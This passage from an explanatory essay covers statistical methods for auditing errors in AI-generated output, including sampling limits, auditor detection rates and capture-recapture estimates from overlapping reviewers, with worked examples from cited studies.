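A sample that size will also probably miss a rare but severe error. If one claim in 1,000 contained an error that could kill a patient, 300 random claims would include no such error 74% of the time. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) makes this objection to sampling in medicine and instead tests AI advice on a fixed set of consultation cases. An auditor can also sample the riskiest outputs more heavily, as long as they still sample the rest and weight the results. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical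 Texts Without Human References?* (2026) took this approach with 3,000 translated passages. It estimated that reviewing the riskiest 20% of the whole collection would catch only about 40% of the major errors. A panel of models had labelled the errors, so the panel's mistakes affect that estimate.

The formula assumes that the claims are independent and that the auditor chose the sample size in advance. Three hundred claims from ten long answers give much less information than 300 from separate answers. Stopping as soon as the results look good also makes the limit too low.

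The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If an auditor catches a third of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, rather than 1%. Auditors may be especially lenient with material that has already passed a check. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic legal evidence, lists this bias among the problems with sampling documents that a search has set aside as irrelevant. Auditors would be less prone to it if flagged and unflagged items were mixed and unlabelled. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a citation study, *GhostCite* (2026), that manually checked 400 references its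 software had passed and 400 it had rejected. Checking the rejected references also reveals false alarms.

Auditors also need to agree on what counts as an error. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues had a model review 1,295 possible errors in AI-written medical notes. The model confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction to reject any it could, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction, although the notes, evidence and model settings were the same. An audit result therefore means little unless the auditor publishes the instructions with it.

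### Two independent reviewers

With two reviewers, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests that the second finds about half of all errors. If 15 is half, there are about 30 in all. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain unseen. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits the mathematician George Pólya with proposing this in 1975 for two proofreaders. If they find a and b errors and share c, then

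total ≈ ab / c

Ecologists use a similar method to count animals, and researchers use it to check automated searches. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) ran two searches for a certain kind of prediction market. One found 49 and the other 56, with 30 appearing in both, so together they found 75 different markets. A version of the formula adjusted for small samples gave an estimate of about 91 in all, with a range of 78 to 104.

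The estimate is far too low when reviewers share blind spots. Errors that are easy to see turn up on both lists, so the overlap is large and the reviewers appear to have found nearly everything. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) used 423 planted defects, so the number missed is known. It compared the pooled results of three separate reviews with a single report from a five-stage process. Both methods found 179 of the defects, the pooled reviews alone found 51, and the five-stage process alone found 11. From these counts, the formula would give about 244 defects in all, with about 3 found by neither method, but the actual number found by neither was 182.

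Two language models are therefore a risky pair of reviewers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on forecasting questions, and notes that the correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. A person and a model should make a better pair, though people also tend to miss certain kinds of errors.

Reviewers who look for different things cause the opposite problem, an estimate that is too high. If one checks references and finds 20 errors while the other checks arithmetic and finds 15, they may have only one error in common, and the formula would then estimate a total of 300. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs, so a small overlap between them could result from differences in what they look for as easily as from a large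 number of unseen errors. False alarms also raise the estimate, since they usually appear on only one reviewer's list. Both reviewers therefore need the same instructions, and someone has to confirm each error before counting it.

The method extends to more than two reviewers. When many of the errors were each found by only one reviewer, many others probably remain unseen, just as an ecologist who catches many species only once has probably missed others. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) applied this method to the issues that human reviewers raise about scientific papers. A paper's reviewers together raised about 27 different issues, and 81% of these came from only one reviewer. The study estimated that a single reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that similar reviewers could raise, and that all of a paper's reviewers together raise about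 31%. The estimated total excludes issues that no such reviewer would ever raise.
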